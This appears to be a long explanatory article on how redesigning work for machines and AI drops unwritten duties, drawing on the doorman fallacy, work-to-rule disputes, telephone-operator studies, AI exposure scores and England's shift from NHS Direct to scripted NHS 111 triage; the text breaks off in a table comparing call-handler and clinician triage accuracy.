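# What gets silently dropped when work is redesigned to fit what machines can do

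## Jobs, tasks and the duties nobody writes down

Work redesign is a change in how an organization divides, orders or records work so that a machine can do part or all of it. It usually begins with a description of the job, which nearly always leaves out some of what the worker does. Colleagues and customers come to depend on this unwritten work. When a machine takes over the described part, the unwritten work may pass to somebody else, turn out not to matter, or stop without anyone having decided to stop it. The problem has grown with AI agents, which are AI systems that use tools to carry out many steps toward a goal without a person directing each one. An employer can give an agent a whole role, and this can create a specification gap, which is the difference between the instructions a system received and what the people who rely on it need done.

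The British advertising executive Rory Sutherland gives a well-known example in *Alchemy* (2019), in a passage quoted in Kinkead's *AI and the Hotel Doorman*. A hotel seeking only to cut costs defines its doorman's role as opening the door, then replaces him with an automatic one. But the doorman also hailed taxis, provided security, discouraged vagrants and recognized customers. His presence signaled the hotel's status, which may have let it charge more for a room. Sutherland calls this mistake the "doorman fallacy". In *Reducing activities to their core misses the point* (2018), he had already complained about technologists who define an operation's function very narrowly, strip out whatever that function does not need and automate what is left.

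The doorman is an illustration rather than evidence. Sutherland names no hotel and gives no room rates from before and after, and guests at a budget hotel might well miss none of this. *Doormen*, a 2005 study by the sociologist Peter Bearman quoted in Habitat's *At the Doors*, found that doormen in New York apartment buildings know what their tenants eat, which movies they watch and whom they spend time with. An automatic door gathers no such knowledge, but whether losing it leaves a building worse off will vary from one building to the next.

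A role is everything others rely on a jobholder to do, whether or not it is written down. A task is a piece of work that someone can describe and assign separately from the rest of the role, such as opening the door in a doorman's job. An unlisted duty is something the jobholder does, and others rely on, that appears in no job description or performance measure. A habit that nobody would miss is therefore not a duty. A judgment call is a decision that the written procedure does not settle, including a decision to depart from it. A doorman makes one when he decides whether the man sheltering under the awning is a vagrant or a guest's father.

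### Working to rule

Trade unions have known for generations that jobs involve more than their descriptions list, and they use this as a tactic. In a work-to-rule, as the political scientist James C. Scott explains in *Seeing Like a State* (1998), employees follow every regulation meticulously and perform only the duties in their job descriptions. Work slows drastically or stops, even though everyone is still at their post following instructions. During a long dispute at Caterpillar, the equipment manufacturer, workers dropped the quicker methods they had devised on the job and went back to the procedures the company's engineers had specified, knowing this would slow production and lower quality. Scott concludes from such cases that formal order is always to some degree "parasitic on informal processes" that it does not recognize and cannot create by itself, a claim he calls a truism.

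A dispute in Canada shows how small the missing pieces can be. In December 2016, the Government of Nova Scotia announced in *Schools Closed Due to Safety Concerns* (2016) that every public school in the province would close to students from the following Monday because the teachers' union had issued work-to-rule directives. Global News reported that the directives ruled out supervising students at lunch and recess. More than 43,000 students were supervised at lunch, and the government feared that children whose buses came more than 20 minutes before class could be stranded in schoolyards. The schools reopened on the Tuesday. In the government's *Schools to Reopen, Statement by Minister* (2016), the education minister explained that principals could now arrange supervision at lunch and for 20 minutes before and after school, and could use their cellphones early and late in the day.

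This was a forecast of harm, since the schools closed before anyone could be stranded. The government also had a motive to stress the danger, because it planned to introduce legislation that same Monday to impose a contract on the teachers. The union said it had sent the province its clarification on supervision the Friday before. Even so, the schools closed partly over who would watch a yard for 20 minutes and when a principal could pick up a phone.

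Work-to-rule is a crude measure of unlisted duties. *The law on industrial action*, from the British workplace advisory body Acas, defines it as refusing work that is optional under the contract, such as overtime. UNISON Northern Ireland, a union branch for public service workers, drew up a list of actions for health staff that includes taking every contractual break and working no unpaid hours, as well as no longer covering for absent cleaners, porters and clerks. So part of any slowdown comes from fewer hours and only part from missing duties. Staff also intend the slowdown, and they can follow a rule more zealously than its author meant. Claims about the size of the effect tend to come from one side of a dispute. When nearly 4,000 staff at HM Land Registry, which records property ownership in England and Wales, began working to rule, a union official told the Law Gazette that the agency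 relied heavily on goodwill to clear its backlogs, but that was the union's prediction.

NHS Employers' *Managing industrial action*, guidance for managers in the British health service, warns that withdrawing goodwill may breach an implied term of faithful service. If that is right, some duties are part of the contract even though nobody wrote them down.

### Four kinds of unlisted duty

Most of the duties that go missing fall into four kinds, and a redesign can threaten one kind without affecting the others.

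The first unwritten duty is noticing what nobody asked about. The Christian Science Monitor's *Between New Yorkers and New York* describes a New York doorman named Alvarez who saw that a visitor had left her car unlocked and dashed out to take care of it. A list of a doorman's tasks wouldn't include checking visitors' cars, and even if it did, it would omit whatever odd thing came up the next day.

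Departing from a procedure that does not fit is a different skill, because a written instruction exists and someone has to see that it is wrong for the case. Scott describes a farmer's almanac that advises planting corn after a date such as May 20. A date that suits southern Connecticut will not suit Vermont, and one that works in the valleys will not work on a north-facing slope. A farmhand who is told to plant on the 20th but waits because the hillside is still cold is doing the job properly. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of ‘human factors’*, cite ample evidence that breaking the rules can be safer than keeping them, particularly in non-standard situations. But Dekker (2003), in *Failure to adapt or adaptations that fail*, describes a double bind in which operators may stick to a procedure they needed to adapt, or adapt it and fail.

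Coordinating with others means making small arrangements to cover for a colleague, pass on a message or wait for someone to finish. An everyday example from Nova Scotia is covering for a sick principal. The provincial government told parents it was uncertain whether a teacher could step in under the union's directive, and the later settlement let teachers take charge when no administrator was in the school. Duties like this fall between two roles, so even a careful description of either role may leave them out.

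The last category is looking after people or things in one's charge. The Nova Scotia minister had heard that educational assistants might not be there to meet students with special needs as they got off the bus. Unlike noticing, this duty continues whether or not anything unusual happens. On most mornings the assistant waits and the child arrives without incident. The categories overlap, as when Alvarez noticed the car and then looked after it.

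### Five steps of a work redesign

The main conclusion of a research review in the National Academies' *People and Technology in the Workplace* (1991) was that the sequence of events from choosing a tool to using it in daily work strongly predicts what happens to the organization afterwards. Splitting a redesign into steps therefore helps show where a duty can be dropped. The order below is simplified, since real projects double back and some skip a step.

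1. Describe the job. Someone writes down what the work consists of, from manuals, interviews or watching people do it. Hollnagel and Dekker distinguish work-as-imagined, the assumptions people hold about how work should go, from work-as-done, and argue that the two always differ. A duty that exists only in work-as-done never enters the description. Nothing later in the process will restore it unless somebody goes looking.

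2. Select what the machine can do. A duty can appear in the description and still vanish here, because the machine cannot do it and nobody assigns it to a person. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge saw a related problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). In Hollnagel and Dekker's summary, the designer who tries to eliminate the operator still leaves the operator whatever the designer could not think how to automate, often without adequate support. If those leftovers look too slight to justify a post, they may end up with no one.

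3. Reshape the work around it. Forms, menus and schedules change so that the machine gets what it needs. Hollnagel and Dekker model the machine as a finite automaton, which consists of a set of inputs, a set of outputs, a set of internal states, and two rules. One rule takes the current state and the input and gives the next state; the other takes the same pair and gives the output. For an input outside the set, the rules have no answer. The machine then does nothing or falls back on a default, or it misreads the input and lands in a state that nobody anticipated. People around it must therefore answer in the categories it accepts, and an observation that fits no category ("the guest in 12 looked unwell") has nowhere to go. The model suits menus and forms better than it suits current language models, which take free text, though the records behind them may still have fixed fields.

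4. Hand over. The machine starts work and the person moves to another post or leaves, taking along whatever lived only in that person's habits. Knowledge can also fail to travel the other way, from the designers to the people who remain. Hollnagel and Dekker cite the Boeing 737 MAX, an airliner with software that could take over and push the nose down. Boeing insisted that pilots coming from earlier 737s needed no training, and neither pilots nor airlines knew that the software existed. After the handover the pilots still had the duty to step in, without the knowledge it required, and two aircraft crashed.

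5. Measure the result. Managers usually rely on a proxy measure, a number that stands for the quality of the work. The psychologist Paul Fitts and nine co-authors admitted the difficulty in a 1951 report on air traffic control, from which de Winter and Dodou (2011) quote in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*: researchers usually cannot deal directly with ultimate goals such as safety, and must look for nearer indices for parts of the system. Those indices tend to follow the description from step 1, so a duty missing from the description is missing from the results as well. Sutherland's hotel could count the wages it saved and the times the door opened, and both figures would look excellent. Any loss would turn up in room rates much later, with nothing to connect it to the door.

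### Swapping a machine for a person

The second step rests on the assumption that a machine can replace a person one task at a time and leave everything else as it was. The classic expression of this assumption is the Fitts list, from the same 1951 report. Six of its eleven statements name things that humans did better at the time, including improvising, reasoning inductively and exercising judgment. The other five name things that machines did better, such as repetitive work, fast responses and deductive reasoning. A designer who applied the list literally would give each function to whichever performs it better. Engineers later nicknamed this approach MABA-MABA, for "men are better at, machines are better at".

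In *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, Dekker and Woods (2002) reject the whole method of assigning work by comparing people with computers. They object that automation changes the kind of work people do and forces them to adapt their skills and routines, so the work left over is no longer what the designer set aside for them. They also deny that people and computers have fixed strengths and weaknesses to compare. In their view, developers should ask how people and machines can get along together instead of who does what.

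A 1996 hospital study, which Hollnagel and Dekker retell, shows how a new machine can create an unlisted duty. Operating teams had received new equipment for monitoring patients on heart-lung bypass. To follow rapid changes in blood pressure, they had to set up the display before every procedure. Technicians plugged in the cables, labeled each channel, zeroed the sensors, assigned channels to a particular window and brought that window up on the screen. No designer had planned this routine, but staff came to call the result the "normal" screen. Losing such a duty can be a gain, because neither staff nor patients would have reason to regret it if a better monitor made the setup unnecessary.

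De Winter and Dodou defend the list. They argue that designers still have to decide what to automate, and that theories about human-machine partnership give no explicit answer. The list does describe what has tended to happen, with routine tasks going to machines and planning and diagnosis staying with people. They also note that Fitts and his co-authors warned that pilots who relied on the autopilot might lose manual skill, and that people might fail to take over when a machine broke down. They concede that not all eleven statements still hold, because machines have improved. Fitts was harsher in 1962, calling the attempt at a list "trivial and somewhat misleading".

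This defense is partly right, since somebody does have to choose, and "get along together" gives an engineer with a deadline little guidance. But a comparison of functions can only include functions that someone has already named, so even a careful comparison leaves out unlisted duties. Hollnagel and Dekker say that a straight swap works only if the parts don't interact and there is no appreciable wear. An automatic door meets the first requirement in a building where the doorman only opened the door, but not in Sutherland's hotel, where the doorman also saw who came through it.

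## How a job is turned into a list of tasks

Sutherland's hotel made its mistake at the first step of the redesign, when somebody wrote down that a doorman opens the door. Most job descriptions are more careful. An analyst may work from the official procedure, records of finished work, recordings of people doing the job or a job advert, and each method captures some duties and misses others. Telephone operators are an unusually clear example, because in the early 1990s two groups of researchers at American telephone companies described operators' work by different methods and reached nearly opposite views of it.

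### Project Ernestine

New England Telephone was considering new workstations for its toll and assistance operators, who answered when a caller dialed 0. They put through calls such as collect and calling-card calls, and recorded who was to pay. The parent company, NYNEX, estimated that each second cut from the average call would save about $3 million a year. The new workstation filled its screen faster and needed fewer keystrokes. A simple calculation based on those two facts put the expected saving at 4.1 seconds per call, or 18.6%.

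*Project Ernestine* (Gray, John and Atwood, 1993) checked that promise with GOMS, a method that breaks skilled work into goals, elementary actions, methods that combine the actions, and rules for choosing between methods. On each call, an operator had to settle who should pay, at what rate, and when the connection was complete enough to leave the line. The researchers broke these goals into actions lasting a fraction of a second, such as moving the eyes to a line on the screen, recognizing a code or pressing a key. Some actions overlap, since an operator can read the screen while greeting the caller. The length of a call therefore depends on its critical path, the longest chain of actions that have to wait for one another. Removing a keystroke that is not on this path saves no time.

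The models predicted that the new workstation would be 0.63 seconds slower per call. NYNEX meanwhile ran a four-month trial with real callers and 24 operators on each machine. After the operators had used the new workstation for a month, it was 0.65 seconds slower, which would have cost the company almost $2 million a year. Most keystrokes fell in moments when the operator was waiting for the customer or the network anyway. The faster screen also saved little time, because an operator needed only its first line to begin the greeting. The models' predictions were off by more than 20% for eight of the 15 kinds of call, but these errors partly canceled out in the average.

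John (1990) describes how the researchers inferred the operators' methods from watching experts at work and from videotapes of their calls. But the method needs routine work, and the researchers selected calls that were routine. They started with 20 categories of call, chosen because they were frequent or of special interest to the company, which together made up 88% of completed calls. In some categories they excluded calls that more than one operator had handled. They ended with models of 15 categories, which assumed that operators recognize each situation and carry out a practiced method "rather than engage in problem solving".

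In one of the recorded calls, the customer gave far more information than the operator needed, and the operator politely waited for them to finish. The call lasted almost twice as long as a typical call of its kind. A model of that call can represent the operator's courtesy only as time spent listening.

### What the operators did

In *Telephone Operators as Knowledge Workers*, Muller, Carr and colleagues (1995) studied another company, U S WEST, and mostly another job, directory assistance, in which operators look up phone numbers for callers. Their average call took less than half a minute, and here too the company cared about tenths of a second.

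At the start of the study, staff from the company's training organization helped lay out the steps of a call on cards. Some cards stood for the operator's goals and strategies, so the description included thinking from the start. The researchers then filmed ten operators, recruited by the union, for an hour each. The operators watched their own tapes and commented on what they had been doing. The researchers analyzed 50 calls per operator. Of these calls, 53% involved at least one type of what they called knowledge work, and 31% involved more than one. Knowledge work included helping callers work out what to ask for and using knowledge of schools, neighborhoods or public offices that was not in the database. When a caller requested "vialsystics", one operator asked whether the caller meant birth records. Another asked whether an offense had been a moving violation, to find the right court.

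In more than half of directory assistance calls, callers helped by volunteering something beyond the town and the name, the two items the company trained operators to ask for. These calls were more likely to involve knowledge work. Engineers who hoped to automate directory assistance were designing around the same two items, so their systems would have had no way to use a clue like "it's near the stadium."

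An observer at a second office, 700 miles away and with different workstations, scored 410 calls handled by eight operators and found knowledge work in 41% of them. The link with volunteered information was not statistically significant this time. The observer had no tapes and may have missed subtler cases.

Only one person in the study held the job that Gray and colleagues had modeled. A researcher sat with this toll operator for a weekday morning and scored 128 calls, 38% of which involved significant knowledge work. The operator explained international dialing in terms the caller could follow, tested lines, and worked out whether a call had failed because of another operator's mistake, a database error or a network fault. After learning that a big forest fire in Montana might disrupt service, the operator used that information to help a customer find another way to reach someone on the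 far side of the fire. Customers' calls were sometimes the company's first notice of trouble, so toll operators also diagnosed faults and reported them to other offices. The Ernestine models have no goal of this kind and end when the operator has settled the payment, the rate and the connection.

The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Operators put a call through in 46% of that morning's calls, and at most about one in six of those needed knowledge work, so the Ernestine description fits the calls it covered fairly well. By the same arithmetic, well over half of the remaining calls needed such work. Gray and colleagues reported 88% coverage of completed calls, which presumably exclude a customer's call about a dead line.

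One operator on one morning is thin evidence, and Muller and colleagues call the result tentative. They also devised the categories of knowledge work and decided which calls fit them. The company and the union were already writing "knowledge worker" descriptions for other jobs, so both had some interest in finding skill. The researchers did not know how much any of it affected customers' view of the service. A rephrased question counts as knowledge work even if the caller would have got the right number without it. Reporting a network fault is more likely to be a duty that others rely on, because repair staff cannot fix a fault nobody has told them about.

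### Why the two methods saw different jobs

*Project Ernestine* described telephone operators' work as involving no problem solving, while the U S WEST study found that operators solved problems all day. In *Invisible Work of Telephone Operators*, Muller (1999) asked how one group could have missed evidence that the other found so compelling, and concluded that invisibility comes from the analyst's perspective, not from the work itself. Star and Strauss (1999), in *Layers of Silence, Arenas of Voice*, argue more generally that people always see work through some selection of indicators, such as straining muscles or a finished object.

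Gray and colleagues measured seconds per call. On that measure, a pause in which the operator works out which court the caller needs only makes the call longer. Muller's team asked operators what they had been thinking, which naturally brought thinking to light. The call times and the operators' answers were both recorded accurately, but the answers may overstate how much thinking was involved, since people explaining their own work to a researcher have some reason to make it sound considered.

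Written records also hide work because part of an office worker's job is to make the records orderly. Suchman's *Office Procedure as Practical Action* (1983) follows a clerk and a supervisor in the accounting office of a large corporation. The procedure was to match each invoice with its purchase order and a list of the goods received, check the prices and tax, then pay the invoice and file the documents together. One day a supplier sent an overdue bill for two items from an order of eight. The purchase order was missing. The receiving list showed that all eight items had arrived, but the files showed payments for only two, and the supplier said the overdue bill was the last.

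After a long search, the clerk noticed that one of the paid invoices was a second page and that its tax did not match the goods it listed. A missing first page covering the other four items would explain everything. The supervisor told the clerk to promise to pay the overdue bill and ask the supplier for the page.

Once that page arrived, the file would show goods ordered, received, billed and paid for, as the procedure required. An analyst who described the job from such files would find the official steps but no trace of the search. Suchman concludes that standard procedures specify the result but not necessarily how to reach it. This was a single episode in a preliminary study, but the difficulty applies to any description drawn from finished records. Software that matched invoices automatically would process the easy ones and stop at this one, which does no harm as long as someone who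 knows how to search is still there.

### From O*NET to exposure scores

Many current estimates of what AI can take over start from O*NET, a database in which the US Department of Labor describes the tasks that make up each occupation. Few involve watching anyone work. The most influential example is *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou and colleagues, 2023). *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026) traces its later use. For the 2023 paper, human raters and a language model judged whether a tool based on a language model could cut the time for each O*NET work activity by at least half without lowering quality. The paper combined those judgments into an exposure score for each occupation, the percentage of its tasks that such a tool could assist with. By this measure, 80% of US workers had at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and 19% had at least half.

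A duty that is missing from O*NET cannot affect the score. In a passage that Lund and colleagues quote, Eloundou and colleagues doubt whether occupations can be broken down entirely into tasks, and suspect that the approach omits skills "tacitly required for competent performance of a job". They add that their analysis would be largely invalid if the breakdown did not represent how people do most of the work.

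Lund and colleagues object that other researchers often leave out this warning when they reuse the scores in studies meant for policymakers. They also cite a 2026 replication by Yin and colleagues, in which three newer language models applied the same rubric and produced average exposure estimates that differed 3.6-fold. Their scores differed most for supervisors and for jobs that combine mental and physical tasks. Lund and colleagues read this as a sign that task lists fail where judgment and relationships matter most. That may be right, although raters can also disagree for more ordinary reasons, such as a vaguely worded task.

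### A team redesigned from its job adverts

O*NET gives everybody in the same occupation the same list of tasks. In *Beyond Automation*, Ledingham, Hollins and colleagues (2025) worked from job adverts instead, and the August 2026 revision of their study covers 283,484 vacancies in the UK Civil Service. They scored each task from 0 to 1 by how much of it current AI systems could do, and the choice of list changed the results considerably. Economists averaged 0.53 on O*NET's 13 tasks but 0.39 on the tasks in the service's own adverts.

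The researchers then had language models redesign individual posts and whole teams. They follow one role through every stage, a mid-level human resources post in a team that analyzes workforce data, whose holder deals with the people who use the team's reports. A language model extracted six tasks from about 3,100 characters of the job advert. The researchers estimated the hours for each task from its order in the advert, assuming that each takes three quarters as long as the one before it, and scaled the total to a 37-hour week.

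| Task in the advert | Share AI could do | Hours a week |
|---|---|---|
| Regular reporting and insight on staffing | 0.68 | 11.25 |
| Engaging with stakeholders | 0.28 | 8.44 |
| Coordinating with customers | 0.31 | 6.33 |
| Communicating with senior leaders | 0.26 | 4.75 |
| Gathering requirements for automated solutions | 0.45 | 3.56 |
| Designing and building automated solutions | 0.63 | 2.67 |

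The role belongs to a team of eight posts. In the team exercise, every team loses one post, and a language model picks which. It picked one of two posts in a data analyst role, on the grounds that about 26 of that role's 37 weekly hours went on routine reports, dashboards and charts. It also had to name any of the analyst's tasks that still needed a person, for example because they depended on a personal relationship or physical presence. The remaining staff take on these "protected" tasks, and the rest of the post's work is removed with the post. The model protected two tasks: agreeing needs with senior leaders and drawing out requirements for strategic reports.

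This kind of protection does catch some tasks that are easy to overlook. In a post that consists mostly of dashboards, negotiating with a director over what a report should cover survived because the advert mentioned it. The model could not protect anything the advert left out. To take a hypothetical example that isn't in the study, if the departing analyst was the only person who remembered that one department always sent in its absence figures late, the model would have had no way to preserve that knowledge.

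A task on the list can also include a duty that the list doesn't mention. The redesign kept the human resources post, but the model marked its regular reporting as work for AI, which freed 11.25 hours a week. It then proposed 11 hours of new work to fill the gap. Three of those hours were for checking AI-generated reports for plausible but wrong conclusions, such as a sudden apparent rise in departures caused by a data-loading error. Two more were for explaining anomalies whose cause, such as a restructuring, was not in the data. A careful person who compiled the reports by hand would probably have done both already. Because the list had a single entry for all of this work, the redesign removed the checking along with the compiling, then added the checking back as a new task.

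It could do so only because the roles had spare time. The model is allowed to add work up to the spare time in each role, and seven of the 80 teams in the main results received no added work. Ledingham and colleagues say these additions show what work a model can plausibly generate for people, not that the work exists or that anyone would value it. No manager or postholder checked the redesigns. In 66 of the 80 teams the model also merged roles, which assumes that one person can take on another's work without loss.

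The gaps in the adverts may matter less than this suggests. Ledingham and colleagues describe adverts as promotional, and in their experience the tasks that Civil Service adverts leave out tend to be routine administration, which AI is more likely to be able to do. If so, a fuller list would often show more scope for automation, and many of the omitted tasks would not be missed. This is an impression, though, and has not been measured. Some routine chores also matter to other people, as the Nova Scotia schools found with lunchtime supervision.

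### Strong and weak bundles

A list of tasks also leaves out the cost of separating them. Garicano, Li and Wu (2026) build an economic model around that cost in *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle*. They object to forecasts that infer job losses directly from the tasks exposed to AI, because "labor markets price jobs, not tasks", and a job is a bundle of tasks. In their model, a job has two tasks, and AI can either assist the worker with one of them or do that task alone, leaving the worker with the other.

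In a weak bundle, the tasks can be separated at little cost. AI takes over one task and the job narrows, and workers can lose out if cheaper production does not raise demand enough. In a strong bundle, nobody can reassign the tasks independently, so AI improves the worker's performance without replacing them. Notes from Princeton on the theory list three things that can hold a bundle together: actions that have to be synchronized, knowledge from one task that helps with another, and results that can only be measured jointly.

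The toll operator's job looks like a fairly weak bundle. Calls to arrange billing and calls for help arrive separately, so a telephone company could give the calling-card calls to a machine and keep people for the rest. By Muller and colleagues' figures, little would be lost, because putting calls through seldom needed knowledge work. The accounting clerk's job is a stronger bundle. The clerk found the missing page while comparing the same papers used in the routine matching, and someone who saw only the rejected cases might not have known the files well enough to find it.

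Garicano and colleagues present bundling as a force that protects jobs. But it protects an unlisted duty only if the person redrawing the job knows what would be lost by splitting it. A task list is a poor guide to that, because a strong bundle looks like a weak one when its tasks are written on separate lines. The employer may then split the bundle and discover the loss later, or never connect the loss with the split.

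*Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* (Gans, 2026) finds that bundling can preserve a top job while eliminating the less expert role that used to include the automated task. It also shows that AI can regroup tasks into different jobs without automating any of them, by reducing the context lost when work passes from one task to another. These theoretical results explain why two jobs with the same exposure score could fare differently, but someone still has to find out which kind of bundle a particular job is.

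### When a task list is good enough

Task lists are practical for studying large numbers of jobs. Muller's team needed ten hours of film, a commentary from every operator and a group of analysts to describe one job in one office. Nobody could do that for 283,484 vacancies. Closer methods, such as observation and recorded commentary, reveal more but take far more work per job.

The scores built on lists also help predict where hiring falls. Ledingham and colleagues found that roles with higher exposure later had weaker recruitment. Lund and colleagues, despite their criticism, report work by Frank and colleagues (2025) in which a combination of five exposure measures explained 29.8% of the variation in unemployment risk between occupations, although no single score did well. These findings don't show whether the employers lost anything of value, since an employer can stop hiring for a post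 and only later miss what its holder did.

EIG's *The Last Ten Per Cent* defends analysis by task as the right place to start, but says the mistake is to treat the job as a checklist and cross out the exposed tasks one by one. The remaining tasks may change in character or grow once the others are gone. Economists have not settled whether tasks are a sufficient unit of analysis. Autor (2026), in *LAIbor Economics*, includes among the field's big questions whether it needs "a richer notion of jobs".

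How much an omission matters depends on what the list is for. The Ernestine models left out fault reports and emergencies, yet their forecast came within 0.02 seconds of the trial result. The omission did no harm because an operator would still answer those calls whichever workstation the company chose. If the same 15 models had been the specification for a machine to replace the operator, callers would have had no one to tell about a dead line.

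## How scripts and software replaced judgment in call centers

The telephone operators in the Ernestine trial got a new workstation but could still decide how to deal with each caller. Other employers have replaced some of the worker's judgment with a fixed sequence of questions, so that a person with less training, or a machine, can take the call. England did this nationally when it replaced NHS Direct, a health line on which nurses gave the advice, with NHS 111, on which people without clinical training follow software. Researchers have since compared the scripted decisions on almost 99,000 calls with clinicians' decisions on the same calls.

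### From NHS Direct to NHS 111

NHS Direct opened in 1998. It took 3.5 million calls in 2000–01 and had the equivalent of 1,150 full-time nurses at 22 sites, according to the National Audit Office's *NHS Direct in England* (2002). A call handler usually answered first and then passed the caller to a nurse, a minister told Parliament (Hansard, 2002). Between 20% and 30% of callers only wanted health information and did not need a nurse.

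The nurses also used software, which gave them a script and recommended an outcome. They dealt with problems it did not cover, weighed circumstances it could not use, and could override it, although some managers required them to follow its recommendation. Their decisions varied a good deal. O'Cathain, Webber and Nicholl (2003), in *NHS Direct*, gave the same 119 scenarios to nurses at four call centers with different software and found only "fair" agreement about what the callers should do. The scenarios came from ambulance calls of the lowest priority, yet the nurses sent between 21% and 31% of them back to the ambulance service, depending on the software.

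The service had a good safety record, with 29 adverse events in three years, or fewer than one for every 220,000 calls. But the NAO found that only 64% of callers reached a nurse within five minutes in September 2001, against a target of 90%. Over the previous year, one caller in five waited more than half an hour for a nurse to ring back.

NHS 111 began in four pilot areas in 2010 and spread across England from 2013. NHS Direct closed in March 2014. The new service promised a free number that people could remember, a consistent assessment, and referral to the right place the first time. Turner, O'Cathain and colleagues (2012), in *Evaluation of NHS 111 pilot sites*, set out how a call worked:

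1. The caller dials 111, or another service, such as an out-of-hours doctor, switches the call there.
2. A call handler takes the basic details.
3. The handler reads out questions from NHS Pathways, software for triage, which means sorting cases by how urgently they need attention. The answers to certain key questions determine what clinical skills the patient needs and how soon.
4. The software matches that result with a directory of local services and lists the suitable ones that are open. If the result is an ambulance, the request goes straight to the dispatch queue, and nobody at the ambulance service assesses the patient again.

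BMJ's *NHS 111 increases ambulance and urgent and emergency care use* (2013) reported that handlers in the pilots still referred 28% of the calls they triaged to a nurse for advice. But while a nurse with software normally decided what a sick caller should do in NHS Direct, the software usually decided in NHS 111, based on answers a handler had entered.

### One call through both services

One of the NHS 111 calls that Turner and colleagues examined concerned a child with a headache and vomiting, whom a family doctor had recently diagnosed with migraine. The handler went through the questions, and the result was an emergency ambulance. Clinicians who later listened to the recording thought advice on pain relief would have been better, with a further review if the child did not improve.

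NHS Direct's procedures suggest how the service might have handled this call. A call handler would have taken the details and passed them to a nurse, who might have rung back more than half an hour later. The nurse would also have had questions on a screen, and the software might well have recommended urgent care. But a nurse who heard about the diagnosis could have asked whether this attack was like earlier ones, then suggested painkillers and told the parents when to call again. A more cautious nurse might have sent the ambulance anyway, because headache and vomiting in a child can also be signs of meningitis.

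The NHS 111 handler could hear about the diagnosis as well as a nurse could, but lacked the training to judge how much it mattered. A script for people without that training has to allow for the worst explanation of the symptoms. That is sensible when nobody on the call can rule it out, but it means some children with migraine will get an ambulance.

The script could also direct patients to less urgent care than they needed. A patient with a history of heart trouble reported a low pulse, nausea and sweating. NHS 111 advised him to see his doctor the same day, and he ended up in a coronary care unit. The reviewers agreed that he should have gone to an emergency department immediately.

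These examples come from a review in which five clinicians listened to 54 calls from one pilot area. The researchers chose more than half of the calls because the callers' survey answers suggested something had gone wrong, so the review cannot show how often mistakes happened. Even in this sample, most reviewers approved of the outcome in 45 of the 53 calls they could judge. They thought five of the other eight outcomes were too cautious and three were not cautious enough.

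All five reviewers complained that handlers asked too many irrelevant questions. One family had been told to ring 111 if a dying relative needed a district nurse, who treats patients at home. When they rang and said this, the handler carried out the full assessment and transferred them to an NHS 111 nurse, who had to contact the district nurses. Other handlers asked about blood thinners, strokes and broken hips when the patient was a child. People who rang back a few hours later had to answer everything again.

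Each of these calls needed somebody to make the simple judgment that the procedure did not fit. A handler needs no clinical training to recognize a family's request for a district nurse. But a service that relies on handlers asking every question cannot easily let them decide which ones to skip, since a handler who skips the wrong question could miss a heart attack.

### Ambulance call-outs in the pilot areas

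The designers of NHS 111 hoped it would relieve pressure on emergency services by sending people elsewhere. To test this, *Impact of the urgent care telephone service NHS 111 pilot sites* (Turner, O'Cathain and Knowles, 2013) compared the four pilot sites with three control sites. The sites covered 3.6 million people, and the data ran from two years before launch to one year after.

Ambulance incidents, in which a crew reaches the patient, rose by 2.9% relative to the control sites (95% confidence interval 1.0% to 4.8%). For an ambulance service that attends 500,000 incidents a year, that would mean 14,500 more. The researchers found no overall change in calls to the emergency ambulance number, visits to emergency departments or use of urgent care. Calls to NHS Direct fell by 19.3%, as one would expect when a new service starts taking its callers.

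The researchers argued, as BMJ summarized it, that triage by handlers without clinical expertise "will inevitably err on the side of caution". In the 2012 evaluation, the effect on ambulance incidents was smallest in Luton, where technical problems had prevented a direct link to the ambulance dispatch queue and staff used a slower manual procedure. Turner and colleagues suggest another possible explanation for the rise, that being able to send an ambulance directly encouraged handlers to do so. If that is right, part of the rise came from removing a second check, and nurses with the same link might have sent more ambulances too.

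There are other reasons to be cautious about the 2.9%. NHFT Libraries Daily Health News' *NHS 111 pilot scheme 'had teething problems'* (2013) notes that the researchers identified 13 other changes to local services during the study, some of them in control sites whose managers had said they planned no changes. When the sites were analyzed separately, only Lincolnshire had a statistically significant rise. The study also did not measure patients' health, so some of the extra ambulances may have gone to people who needed them. NHS Direct itself ran three of the four pilots, so the study compares ways of working more than organizations.

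NHS England, which oversees the health service, dismissed the results as "significantly out of date". According to Management in Practice, NHS England argued that the pilots had received about 400,000 calls in a year, while the national service was by then receiving around 600,000 a month. It also said that ambulances sent by 111 took the same proportion of patients to hospital as those sent through 999, the emergency number. In Pulse's *NHS 111 increases demand for urgent care, say researchers*, a spokesperson added that the pilots had worked to a different specification.

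The point about hospital journeys is fair, because ambulances sent needlessly should take fewer patients to hospital. It is less persuasive if crews take people in as a precaution. NHS England also cited a 0.2% fall in emergency department attendance in areas with 111, but it gave no comparison with other areas. In the same week, its own review recommended giving callers more access to clinicians.

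The effect on cost is just as uncertain. Turner and colleagues estimated that the pilots added £307,000 a month to health spending, partly because callers used other services more, but the plausible range ran from a saving of £118,000 to a cost of £733,000. A rougher estimate for the whole country, with NHS 111 replacing NHS Direct, was a saving of £2.5 million a month. An NHS 111 call costs less than an NHS Direct call, but whether the health service saves money overall depends on what happens after the call, and that spending appears in the budgets of ambulance services and hospitals.

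### The same calls, triaged twice

Clinicians still have a role in NHS 111. About half of callers now go on to an urgent care provider, where a clinician, usually a nurse, calls them back and triages them again. *Safety and accuracy of digitally supported primary and secondary urgent care telephone triage* (Sexton, Grimley and colleagues, 2025) compares the handler's decision with the clinician's for the same patient. It covers 98,946 calls from three providers in northwest England between April 2019 and October 2020, and uses hospital records to identify who went to an emergency department or was in a hospital bed within 24 hours.

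They used two kinds of measure, sensitivity and predictive value. Sensitivity is the share of patients who went to an emergency department that triage had marked as urgent, so low sensitivity means triage missed many of them. Predictive value is the share of patients marked as urgent who then went, so low predictive value means many false alarms. A service that told every caller to come in immediately would have perfect sensitivity and very poor predictive value.

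| | Call handlers | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| Callers told they needed care within two hours | 71% | 20% |
| Share of those callers who went to an emergency department (predictive value) | 20.8% | 46.0% |
| Share of emergency department patients whom triage had told to get care within six hours (sensitivity) | 93.5% | 80.4% |
| Share of the most urgent emergency department patients whom triage had told to get care within one hour | 52.5% | 23.2% |

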